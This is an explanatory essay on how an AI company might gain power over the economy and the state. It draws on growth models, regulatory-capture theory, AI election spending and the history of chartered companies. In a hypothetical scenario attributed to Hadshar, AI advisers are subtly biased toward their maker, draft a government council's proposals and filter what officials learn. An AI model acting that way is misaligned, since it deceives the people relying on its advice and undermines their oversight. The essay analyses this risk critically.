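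No company is that large relative to the world economy. Hadshar puts the revenue of Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, at about 0.6% of world GDP. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because its revenue includes the cost of goods that other firms made. But starting smaller adds little delay. A firm with 0.1% of world output would need a little over ten years.

The result is much more sensitive to how fast the firm and everyone else grow:

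| Change to the example | Years until the firm equals everyone else |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.9 |
| A one-time tax takes half the firm's productive capacity at the start | 8.0 |
| A yearly tax cuts the firm's growth from 100% to 50% | 12.2 |
| Everyone else copies the technology and doubles output every two years | 13.3 |
| Shortages of chips and energy let the firm double only every 2.5 years | 18.6 |
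| A rival of equal size also doubles every year | Never |

A one-time tax sets the firm back only about a year, because the firm soon doubles again. A yearly tax slows the firm more if it takes money the firm would have reinvested, but outside investors could replace that money if they expected the firm to keep growing.

Competition has a stronger effect. If two firms each start with 1% of output and both double their output every year, neither can ever produce more than half of the total, but together they match everyone else's output in just under six years. Competition would keep one company from dominating the economy but could leave most production in the hands of two companies' owners.

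Copying could stop the process early. If everyone else began to double their output every year after the firm had a three-year lead, its share would stop rising at about 7%. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a country could outgrow all the others. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and their AI would bring the new technology to Germany by showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories. A single company could prevent this more easily than a country, because its managers could refuse any sale that helped a competitor. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter adds that leaks and spying would also decline once only AI systems held the important knowledge, but assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a very strict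 trade embargo.

Chips and energy matter because doubling every year for seven years means producing 128 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power plant or an advanced factory takes one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. The 2.5-year doubling time in the table comes from their toy example, in which automated factories build more automated factories. They think output could later double in months, and that sunlight and minerals would allow many doublings. A government could still slow the firm by withholding building permits, but they answer that a country that did this would fall behind any country that didn't.

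Davidson made a similar calculation for a company trying to outgrow the whole world. He puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital would have to double that capital nine times, to $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasted only nine more months, it would have to double every month. Davidson at first thought this speed unlikely, because he expected doubling to take about a year soon after AI reached human level. He later wrote that it was more plausible if AI had first rapidly improved itself for a period. He concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't, and that the government would have very strong national security reasons to step in.

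The largest gap in the economic argument is that the government could step in. Data centers and factories stand on some state's land, and the government would have plenty of warning of this kind of growth. In the example above, the firm makes only about an eighth of all output after four years, but it would already be impossible to overlook. Even producing half of all output would not make it sovereign as long as soldiers could still occupy its buildings. It would first have to make its own weapons or gain control of the army's machines. Moving abroad would put it under another government, though perhaps one too weak to control it.

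Supporters of the overtaking view can reply that the government might not dare to use its advantage. By the time the company looked dangerous, it might be providing much of the government's tax revenue and running many public services.

### Elections that decide little

Hadshar describes how this might happen without a coup, in a scenario about a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind, so the US government merges American AI development into a single project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

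By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but the proposal is quietly dropped after the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would collapse the economy and let China overtake the United States. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased toward the company, which less advanced models cannot detect. By 2035 the American economy has tripled. Systems belonging to Apex and its partner draft most of the council's proposals and filter what its other members learn, and the executives see no need to seize power openly, though they could.

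Elections would continue in such a world. Hadshar suggested to 80,000 Hours that political parties might choose candidates with the help of AI systems biased toward the technology companies that run them. The candidates would then compete to offer the most generous payments to voters without jobs, while a small group of owners decided foreign policy and investment.

Nearly everyone in this scenario, including most politicians and most of the rich, loses influence and so has reason to resist. Hadshar counts this among the reasons for optimism. But she thinks people may not understand what is happening in time to act together, because change would be very fast, the companies would keep secrets, and people would get much of their advice from AI systems made by those same companies. She admits that researchers have studied this part of the argument least. It also requires journalists, foreign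 governments and rival developers all to miss the bias in the AI systems' advice for years, or to fail to convince anyone of it.

Voters could also use their remaining power to demand a share of the new wealth. Hadshar expects some redistribution, but she thinks people who live on state payments are in a weaker position than workers who can strike. She compares them to citizens of oil-dependent countries. By her rough figures, oil provides about 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea and 70% in the Gulf states, where ordinary people have little say in politics, but about 30% in Norway, which is a healthy democracy. If Norway stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, other established democracies could probably cope with AI wealth. They might not if the reason was oil's smaller share of revenue, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from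 AI eventually.

Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that rich democracies already give the vote to retired and unemployed people, whose political rights do not depend on their work. Hadshar doubts that a country like the United States would take the vote away. She worries that people would keep the vote but the important decisions would no longer depend on it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power does not by itself mean people have permanently lost control, so anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why the available ways of correcting the concentration would fail. In the coup scenarios, they would fail because a ruler with an obedient robot army can ignore courts and protesters. Hadshar's slower scenario is weaker on this point as long as the government has its own forces, since Apex's influence depends on people continuing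 to trust its systems. In her story, the president proposes to block the merger but gives up after a warning from models that run on Apex's own technology.

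## The view that capital rules through the state

In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, the president gives up a plan because economic models predict a collapse. People who hold the capture view think that elected leaders have long given way to such warnings, and that many of them were accurate. Governments want jobs and tax revenue, which depend on private investment, so they avoid policies that would frighten investors. Firms also fund campaigns, draft laws and hire former regulators. In its strongest form, the view holds that capital has no reason to fight for sovereign power, because the officials who hold that power already use it mostly on capital's behalf. Such officials would be unlikely to stop an AI company from gaining more power.

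The view combines instrumental and structural power. Instrumental power is influence that firms exert deliberately, such as through lobbying and donations. Structural power is influence they have without lobbying, because governments need their investment, jobs or services. *Structural power in comparative political economy* (Fairfield, 2015) argues that either kind can shape policy when it is strong, but that business gets its way more consistently when it has both.

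### Why officials defer without being bribed

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). As Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom began with the decisions that a market economy leaves to private firms, such as where to build, which technology to use and how many people to hire. These decisions affect the public as much as many laws do. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it cannot order the firm to invest, so it has to offer inducements. If firms invest too little, people lose their jobs and blame the government. An official who understands this will defer to business without having to be, in Lindblom's words, "bribed, duped, or pressured."

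Lindblom later compared the market to a prison. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates the idea with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Firms would lay off workers or move abroad, each for its own reasons. This punishment is automatic, so politicians rarely propose such policies.

Blokland's own example of structural power is the car factory that Tesla opened in 2022 in Brandenburg, a state in eastern Germany that many people had left after reunification. Other German states had wanted the factory too. Brandenburg's leaders had to arrange for new roads to be built, a forest to be cleared and a railway station to be moved two kilometers, and the state's economy minister posted admiring photographs of the site. But Tesla was not exempt from German law. It had to go through environmental reviews and deal with local residents' objections. At the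 start of 2022 it still had no final building permit, and the factory opened eight months after production was supposed to begin.

The sociologist Fred Block explained how the same pressure could work on a hostile government. In a 1977 essay, republished by Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, he rejected the common Marxist idea that capitalists understand their shared interests and direct the state accordingly. He thought most of them understood only their own businesses. Officials care more about keeping the whole economy going, because they lose power if it fails. Business confidence connects the two groups. It is the sum of many separate judgments about whether a country is a good place to invest.

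Block traces what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and attempts major reforms:

1. Investors expect inflation and sell the country's currency.
2. The government can reassure them by dropping its reforms. If it goes ahead, prices rise and money leaves the country.
3. To stop this, the government controls prices, imports and the exchange of currency.
4. The controls threaten firms' profits, so firms stop investing. Unemployment rises and goods run short.
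5. The government loses its majority or the next election, or the army removes it.

Nobody has to plan any of this, and Block calls conspiracies "basically superfluous." He drew partly on Chile under Salvador Allende, whom the army overthrew in 1973. But the Nixon administration was trying to damage Chile's economy, so it is hard to tell how much harm uncoordinated investors would have done.

Block also explains when the veto fails. In a major war, the government controls the movement of capital, military orders keep factories busy, and businesses are afraid to look unpatriotic. In a depression, firms have already stopped investing, so threatening to stop has little effect. Governments expanded their powers most in such periods, though business regained much of its influence once the economy recovered. The exception could apply to AI, because officials who believe they are in a race with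 China may claim wartime powers over the industry, and voters may accept it.

Block describes a power that investors hold as a group to stop government policies. No single investor can use it to command a government. A company comes closer to commanding a government only if the government needs it and could not replace it.

The company may need the government just as much. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, describes structural power as mutual dependence. Washington could not let its largest banks fail in the financial crisis, but those banks earned most of their money in the United States and could not do without access to that market. He thinks scholars of domestic politics have mostly noticed the state's dependence on business, and scholars of international politics have mostly noticed business's dependence on the state.

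### When a government can still tax capital

*Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025) separates a weak claim from a strong one about how strictly investors limit what a government can take from owners of capital. The weak claim is that capitalism sets some limits on how income is divided, since firms will not operate for long without profits. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it leaves room for very different societies. The strong claim is that the economy settles on one division between wages and profits, and that any attempt to give workers more will make investors stop investing.

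Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the theory with a formal model and found that the answer depends on timing. A simplified version with two years shows why. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can either spend it now or invest it for a year at a return of r. The government taxes only the profit that owners take out and spend, at a rate of t, and leaves reinvested profit alone. The owner's choices are

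spend now: 100(1 − t)

invest, then spend next year: 100(1 + r)(1 − t)

The second amount is always 1 + r times the first, because the tax reduces both by the same proportion. With a return of 10% and a tax of 20%, the owner can have $80 now or $88 next year. With a tax of 60%, the choice is between $40 and $44. The owner earns 10% by waiting in either case, so the higher tax gives them no reason to invest less, and the government can transfer the revenue to workers. An ordinary 60% tax on all profits, by contrast, would cut the return on new investment from 10% to 4%.

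Now suppose the tax is 20% this year and the owner expects 40% next year. Writing t₀ for the current rate and t₁ for the expected one, the value of investing compared with spending now is

(1 + r)(1 − t₁) / (1 − t₀) = 1.1 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.825

The owner can have $80 now or $66 next year, and so will spend the money now instead of investing it. With these numbers, the owner will do this if the expected tax rate is above about 27%. Once the 40% tax is in force and the owner expects it to stay at that rate, investing returns 10% again. The tax therefore reduces investment only while investors are waiting for it to take effect.

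Wallerstein and Przeworski later assumed that capital could move freely between countries. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995), they concluded that this mobility constrains governments further only when investors expect taxes to rise. They therefore doubted that it explained why governments had cut taxes on capital over the previous fifteen years.

These results refute the strong claim in theory, but democracies find it hard to avoid the waiting period. Parties announce their tax plans before elections, and legislatures debate them for months. A new government could act immediately, but investors who had been surprised once might expect it to happen again and hold back investment anyway.

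The tax in this example has a larger problem if the aim is to stop a company from becoming too powerful. It falls on what owners spend, so a company that reinvested everything would pay nothing and could double its production every year, like the firm in the earlier growth example. Przeworski and Wallerstein's static result concerns the division of consumption, and an owner with a modest share of consumption could still control most of the capital. To slow such a company, the government would have to tax reinvested profits or break the company up, which, unlike the tax on spending, would give investors good reason to invest less.

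### How regulators come to serve an industry

Firms can also turn regulation to their advantage. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture, arguing that industries often want to be regulated because the state can keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes and hold up prices in ways that they cannot on their own.

Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 each and gives five firms an extra $100 million each. No customer would read a 300-page proposal to save $5, but each firm would spend a few million dollars on lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule. Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from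 them.

Stigler's theory does poorly with cases in which a government takes the favors back. Congress deregulated airlines and trucking between 1978 and 1980, although most of the established firms in both industries had benefited from the old rules and fought to keep them. (Historians still argue over how far the railroads captured their own regulator.)

Luigi Zingales, another economist, described in 2017 how capture could reinforce itself. As Akimitsu (2026) summarizes the argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, a firm that dominates its market can better afford political influence and has more reason to want it. Because it has few competitors, it earns unusually high profits, which it can spend on politics and would lose if competitors appeared. If it uses its influence to obtain laws that keep competitors out, its profits rise further and it can afford more influence.

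Some evidence supports the first half of this loop. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti matched American mergers between 1999 and 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. After merging, firms spent more on lobbying and were more likely to set up their own lobbying teams. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. One explanation is that a small firm that lobbies for a favorable rule shares the benefit with its competitors, while a merged firm keeps more of it. But firms might also merge when they expect trouble with the government, and more lobbying does not prove that they got what they wanted.

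Whether AI companies have the market power to start such a loop depends on the market. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce that score.

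| Part of the AI supply chain | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The low figure for models covers a broad market. In the narrower market for models that businesses connect to their own software, three companies had an 88% share, according to the estimate mentioned earlier. That market would score at least 2,580 even if the three had equal shares.

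The most concentrated parts of the supply chain give the capture view the least support. Akimitsu points out that they are mostly abroad or held by states, beyond the reach of American antitrust law. Governments fight over them with export controls and subsidies. A monopoly on chipmaking machines may give its owner influence at home, but it also gives the home government leverage over other countries, and so a strong reason to keep the monopoly under its own control.

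### How often business gets its way

The best-known study of whose preferences become American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and of people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded the positions of major interest groups.

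The preferences of affluent people and interest groups both predicted whether the government adopted a policy change. The government adopted roughly 18% of the changes that about one in five affluent people supported, and 45% of those that four in five supported. Middle-income people's views had almost no effect once the other two were taken into account.

Critics have since weakened this result considerably. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on 1,594 of the proposals, or about 90%. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) ran the original statistical model on simulated data and found that it tended to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people, partly because the two groups' views are so similar.

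The study's affluent households are also a poor proxy for the owners of capital. A household at the 90th percentile might be two well-paid teachers, and surveys reach too few billionaires to measure their views separately. The results for interest groups are more relevant, though those groups include unions and associations of retired people as well as business.

Lindblom had a different explanation for why the rich and everyone else agree so often. He suspected that businesses shape public opinion through the media, advertising and education, so that voters seldom ask for anything that would threaten private enterprise. If he was right, researchers using surveys could find that the public gets what it wants and still miss the power of business. He thought this idea needed much more investigation. It also makes the capture view hard to test, because supporters could claim evidence for it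 both when the public agrees with the rich and when the public disagrees and loses.

Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, acknowledges that earlier scholars struggled to explain why business often loses political fights if the state depends on capital. His 2011 book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, offers an explanation. He studied disputes over corporate control, including the rules on hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject, because politicians had nothing to gain from it and relied on the managers' expertise. The managers' advantage shrank when the subject became prominent and politicians could win votes by opposing them.

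Fairfield reaches a similar conclusion using evidence from Latin America. She finds that elections, and above all popular mobilization, can counteract both kinds of business power. Her example is the tax reform that Chile's government proposed in 2014, after several years of large student protests.

If Culpepper is right, AI companies will have the most influence over technical questions, such as who may test a model and what a regulator must prove before blocking one. They will have less influence over subjects voters already care about, such as jobs and children's safety. This limit is not very reassuring, because the technical questions may decide whether a government could stop a company in an emergency.

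### Election money and a leaked bill

AI companies and their investors have also put money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group favors a single set of national rules for AI and opposes stricter state laws, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation of AI. Meta set up its own political groups.

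Leading the Future's $125 million is less than 1% of what all donors spent on American politics in 2024. It could still have a large effect, because a few million dollars can matter a lot in a congressional primary that few people follow. Other politicians may also avoid a subject if they think it will bring an expensive campaign against them. This avoidance would be hard to measure, because it would consist partly of bills that nobody introduced.

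The companies' disagreement counts against the simplest version of the capture view, because an industry that funds both sides is not ruling through either. A supporter could reply that voters are choosing between two positions that AI companies find acceptable, and that nobody with comparable money is paying for a third.

The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published in The Next Web that month, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Model evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in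 wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

Stigler's theory fits a company writing the rules for its own industry, especially rules that would make it hard for the government to act. But all kinds of companies and campaign groups send draft bills to Congress, and Anthropic was asking for more regulation than some of its competitors wanted. The events that followed fit Culpepper's account well. The draft got little public attention until a newspaper published it, and the company then made a concession on at least one provision. Without the leak, Congress might have heard much less from the critics.

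### If AI replaced workers

AI could give a company much more direct structural power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic. Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from many ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to take over other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. Eventually they can cut off a country's access to systems it cannot do without, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

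A company in that position would not depend, as capital does in Block's account, on the combined decisions of thousands of investors. It could make a threat over a single policy and carry it out within hours. Carvalho notes that this part of his argument assumes competitors cannot easily catch up. A government that could switch to another supplier would have much less to fear.

Workers would also lose influence, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues. Block attributed the growth of regulation and public services mostly to pressure from workers and to officials who wanted more power. Without pressure from workers, officials choosing between voters and investors would have one less reason to side with voters.

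But the same change would also remove part of capital's power. An investment strike hurts a government largely because people lose their jobs. If AI did nearly all the work, canceling a new factory would put hardly anyone out of work, and the government would lose only tax revenue and services. A far richer country could also afford to lose some investment. Voters might accept growth of 10% a year instead of 15% in return for safer AI, unless they thought a rival country would pull ahead.

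AI might weaken Lindblom's reason for leaving so many decisions to business. He opposed central planning because planners have too little knowledge, time and mental capacity to run an economy. A government with very capable AI might have enough of all three, or at least enough to keep essential industries running if their owners refused to. But it would need to control the AI, so a government that rented its AI from the companies would gain far less.

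Much therefore depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals for sharing the wealth from AI by how much control they give citizens. A universal basic income gives people money but leaves companies privately owned, subject to taxes and regulation. A sovereign wealth fund makes the government a shareholder, so it can vote on how companies are run and collect dividends even if the companies move abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves. Citizens would have the most control if each owned some equipment and had a switch to turn it off, which would replace workers' current power to strike.

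Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect people who live on transfers to lose them. Rich countries already support retired and disabled people whose work has little market value, and the rich pay their taxes partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes evasion. This is a fair reply to the claim that no government would support people it did not need. It is weaker against the capture view, because today's retirees vote alongside millions of workers who expect to retire.

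A government that holds shares in AI companies gains control over them, but it also earns more when they grow, which gives its officials another reason to be lenient with them. Universal basic capital would give voters the same interest, and they might then punish a politician for a safety rule that lowered their dividends. If the government owned the AI outright, private investors could no longer veto the government's policies, but the officials in charge would not need citizens' work either.

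## Chartered companies that governed territory, and how states took their powers back

Britain allowed the English East India Company, a business with private shareholders, to govern much of India. Parliament ended the company's rule 85 years after its first major intervention. The company is the closest precedent for a private business with sovereign power, and Singh and Reuel mention it as a forerunner of today's technology companies. It was a chartered company, meaning that a state had granted it governing powers in writing, such as taxing, judging and making war. Unlike Standard Oil, it had a large army, so its history is a harder test of the state-prevails view.

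### From trading posts to the taxes of Bengal

Elizabeth I granted the Company's charter on 31 December 1600. It gave a group of London merchants a monopoly of English trade with Asia and let them make rules and punish offenders, provided the rules did not conflict with English law. Swati Srivastava recounts in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) that later charters gave the Company the right to raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers in 1661, control of Bombay in 1669 and the right to mint money in 1677. The voyage to Asia took about five months, so the Crown could hardly have run a war or negotiated a treaty there itself.

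The directors soon wanted more than trade, and in 1689 they told their officials in Bombay that only revenue could "make us a nation in India." The Company's independence brought it into conflict with Parliament, which had grown stronger after the revolution of 1688 (Peers 2012). Parliament first tried competition by authorizing a rival East India company in 1698, but the two merged in 1709 and restored the monopoly.

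In 1757 the Company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. The Company later defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, who in 1765 granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Its most valuable power therefore came from an Indian ruler and not from Britain. In return, the Company promised the emperor a yearly tribute, which it stopped paying within a decade.

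British ministers responded by asking for a share of the revenue. From 1767 the Company paid the government £400,000 a year, and Parliament capped its dividend. The Company kept Bengal, and the Treasury now had a financial interest in the continued flow of taxes. In 1769 Clive, a member of the House of Commons, told the House that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" and had an army of 50,000 men.

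### Famine, insolvency and the Regulating Act

The East India Company's revenue from Bengal was £606,000 in the year before it took over tax collection there and £2.5 million two years later, according to *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012). Then the rains failed in 1769. Company employees bought up rice and sold it at famine prices, while the Company kept collecting taxes and raised the rate. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal soon afterward, admitted that revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard." The Company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5% of its annual revenue there. Hastings estimated that 10 million people had died, roughly a third of the population, while the historian Rajat Datta more recently estimated 1.2 million. In March 1771 the shareholders in London voted to raise their dividend to 12.5%.

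News of the famine reached London in December 1770 and caused outrage, but Parliament did not take control until the Company ran out of money. By 1771 the Company was spending 50% more in Bengal than it collected. When a banking crisis spread across Europe in the summer of 1772, it owed £300,000 to the Bank of England, nearly £1 million in taxes and £1.5 million on bills that its own employees had largely financed. The directors hid this from their shareholders and secretly asked the government for at least £1 million.

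The prime minister, Lord North, proposed a rescue of £1.5 million in exchange for more control over the company. The directors replied that they would rather go without the money than accept his terms, but they had nobody else to borrow from. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes the bargain of 1773 as a loan in return for recognition that the British state had ultimate authority over the Indian territories. The Regulating Act created a governor-general, with a council of four, to oversee all the territories. It also required shareholders to hold £1,000 of stock for a year before they could vote, because Clive and his opponents had been splitting their holdings among hundreds of friends to win company elections.

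The Company kept its army, its monopoly and the administration of Bengal. North chose not to press the question of who owned the province, and he left the monopoly in place because it was the main way of bringing Indian revenue to Britain. Parliament also helped the Company sell its surplus tea in America.

Politicians' own investments may have made them more lenient. Edmund Burke, later the Company's fiercest critic in Parliament, had relatives who speculated heavily in its shares. When the share price collapsed in 1769, it put his new country estate at risk, and for several years afterward he defended the Company's charter against Parliament. Many people also feared the "nabobs," Company employees who came home rich. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* records the worry that the nabobs and those they bribed would form an unbeatable group in the Commons. They could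 be beaten, but the Company's friends helped it get better terms.

### Control by stages, 1784 to 1858

The new arrangement gave Parliament little control over the officials in India. In 1782 Parliament called for Hastings's removal. The directors agreed but changed their minds while he was fighting the Marathas, a powerful Indian confederacy, and he stayed until 1785.

In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to hand the Company's government to commissioners named by Parliament. The Commons passed his bill, but George III let the lords know that he would treat anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the ministry. The Company had campaigned hard against the bill, and this was the closest it came to bringing down a British government, but the ministry would not have fallen without the king's intervention.

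The new prime minister, William Pitt, settled for less. His India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, six government appointees who could direct the Company's policy in India. The government also gained the final say over senior appointments. The directors kept the trade, the daily administration and the right to nominate officials, which let them hand out lucrative jobs. *The East India Company "Interest" and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937) concludes that this system did not change fundamentally until 1858. By that account, it took Britain 19 years from the grant of Bengal's taxes to establish lasting supervision, and another 74 to take over.

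Supervision did not make the Company less aggressive. The 1784 act forbade schemes of conquest, but the Company conquered far more of India after the act than before it. Linda Colley notes in the London Review of Books that by 1815 it had an army of a quarter of a million men. In 1833 the politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay observed that its army was larger than the one the British government ran directly (quoted in Stern 2011, *The Company-State*). The Company's wars mostly suited the British government, which now chose the governors-general who fought them. Burke tried to hold one governor, Hastings, to account by prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal.

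The next two checks came mainly from merchants and manufacturers who wanted the Company's trade. The Charter Act of 1813 opened trade with India to other British firms and declared the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories. The Company kept its monopoly on trade with China and continued to govern India. The act of 1833 ended its commercial business but let it govern for another 20 years on the Crown's behalf. Its shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year, paid from Indian taxes.

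In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the East India Company's army rebelled, and much of northern India joined them. British troops brutally crushed the revolt. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. The Company then did little except pay its dividend until it was dissolved in 1874.

The Company never used its army against Britain, and it was poorly placed to do so. Its directors, shareholders and bank accounts were in London. Its officers were British subjects, most of whom hoped to retire at home, and its ships depended on the Royal Navy for protection. Most of its soldiers were Indians who had little reason to die for its directors. A company with robot soldiers would not need the loyalty of officers and troops.

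### Rival explanations

Scholars disagree about why such companies succeeded for so long and then disappeared. Phillips and Sharman give a practical explanation in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (2020) and in their book *Outsourcing Empire*. Around 1600, European governments could barely administer their own countries. A company could raise long-term capital, protect its trade with its own soldiers, and give its agents a share of the profits. Portugal instead sent royal officials to Asia for three-year terms. Many of them pocketed the king's revenue, and the Dutch East India Company captured many of his ports. The companies lost their advantage when governing large populations began to cost more than they could earn from trade. By the nineteenth century, states also had salaried officials who could govern distant territories.

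According to Peers, Stern argues that the English company governed people and property from the start, in an age when towns, guilds and universities also exercised powers that now belong to states. Stern rejects the idea that it was a business that became a government by accident after Plassey. Raianu (2025), in *Philip Stern, Empire, Incorporated*, writes that Stern links the company's decline to a centralizing national state, which would no longer share authority in this way.

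Srivastava thinks the Company also provoked the state. Using the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders, she argues that after the conquest of Bengal the directors stopped treating their authority as lent by Britain and began to claim it as their own right. In her view, Parliament could tolerate overlapping powers but not this claim. Her evidence shows that the directors' language changed, but they discussed their sovereign rights most often in 1773, when Parliament was passing the Regulating Act, so some of these claims were probably a response to intervention rather than its cause.

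The crisis of 1772 fits Phillips and Sharman's account best, because the Company lost its independence when it could no longer pay its way. Stern's account better explains why Parliament was already quarreling with the Company in the 1690s. The two accounts lead to different predictions about AI. If states take over when a company is losing money and officials can do its work, a profitable AI company whose systems no official understands would meet neither condition. But if states took over because they had come to claim undivided authority, a modern government should react much sooner than eighteenth-century Britain did.

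### Four other private rulers

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, used extreme violence from its earliest years and exterminated the inhabitants of the Banda Islands. By the late eighteenth century its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. But for most of that century its territories cost more to run than its trade earned, and a war with Britain in the 1780s ruined it. A revolutionary Dutch government removed the directors in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799. The state took over the Company's territories and its large debt without having to fight it.

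The Hudson's Bay Company received its charter in 1670 and became rich on furs bought mostly from Indigenous hunters. It discouraged settlers, and in the 1860s its enormous territory had only about 13,000 white inhabitants. Politicians in London and Canada then began to worry that the United States would take the territory, so they bought it from the Company without consulting the people who lived there. The Métis of the Red River, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, formed their own government in protest and won the creation of the province of Manitoba. The Company survived as a retailer until it closed its last stores in 2025.

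In the late nineteenth century, European governments revived the chartered company as a cheap way to claim colonies, especially in Africa. The diamond magnate Cecil Rhodes created the British South Africa Company, which was chartered in 1889, and became prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony in 1890. In December 1895 his administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led about 500 men, most of them Company police, into the Transvaal, an independent republic with rich gold mines. They hoped to support an uprising in Johannesburg, but it barely took place, and the republic's forces captured them within five days.

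The Jameson Raid, a private invasion of a foreign country, embarrassed the British government, some of whose members may have known of the plan. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape. A London court sentenced Jameson to 15 months in prison, but he was released before the end of 1896 and later became prime minister of the Cape too. Britain put the Company's police under an imperial officer but did not revoke the charter, because it would then have had to pay for governing the territory. Company rule in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, ended in 1923, after an almost entirely white electorate had voted for self-government.

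King Leopold II of Belgium came closer to independent rule than any of the companies. Blumlo (2022), reviewing *Outsourcing Empire*, calls his Congo Free State a hybrid of public and private, though not a company-state. Other governments recognized it in 1885. Although Leopold was a constitutional monarch at home, Belgium's ministers and courts had no authority over his rule in Africa. His soldiers and the companies he licensed took hostages, mutilated people and killed them to make villages deliver rubber. Historians' estimates of the population loss run as high as 10 million, though nobody had taken a census. In 1890 the Belgian parliament lent Leopold money in return for an option to annex the territory in 1901, but did not exercise it. Missionaries, the journalist E. D. Morel and the British consul Roger Casement turned the abuses into an international scandal, and Belgium annexed the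 Congo in 1908.

| Private ruler | Start | End of rule | Years | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | 1600 (Bengal's taxes, 1765) | 1858 | 258 (93) | Dividend from Indian taxes until 1874, then £200 for each £100 of stock |
| Dutch East India Company | 1602 | 1799 | 197 | State took over the debts |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670 | 1870 | 200 | £300,000 and about a twentieth of the fertile land |
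| British South Africa Company | 1889 | 1923 (Northern Rhodesia, 1924) | 34 (35) | £3.75 million, and it kept mineral rights |
| Congo Free State | 1885 | 1908 | 23 | 50 million francs for Leopold, 45.5 million for his building projects, and 110 million of debts |

The later rulers lasted decades rather than centuries. Phillips and Sharman attribute the new companies' failure to stronger states. Blumlo notes that governments controlled the companies closely, particularly in matters of war. Still, neither Britain's control over Rhodes's company nor Belgium's option to annex the Congo prevented a disaster.

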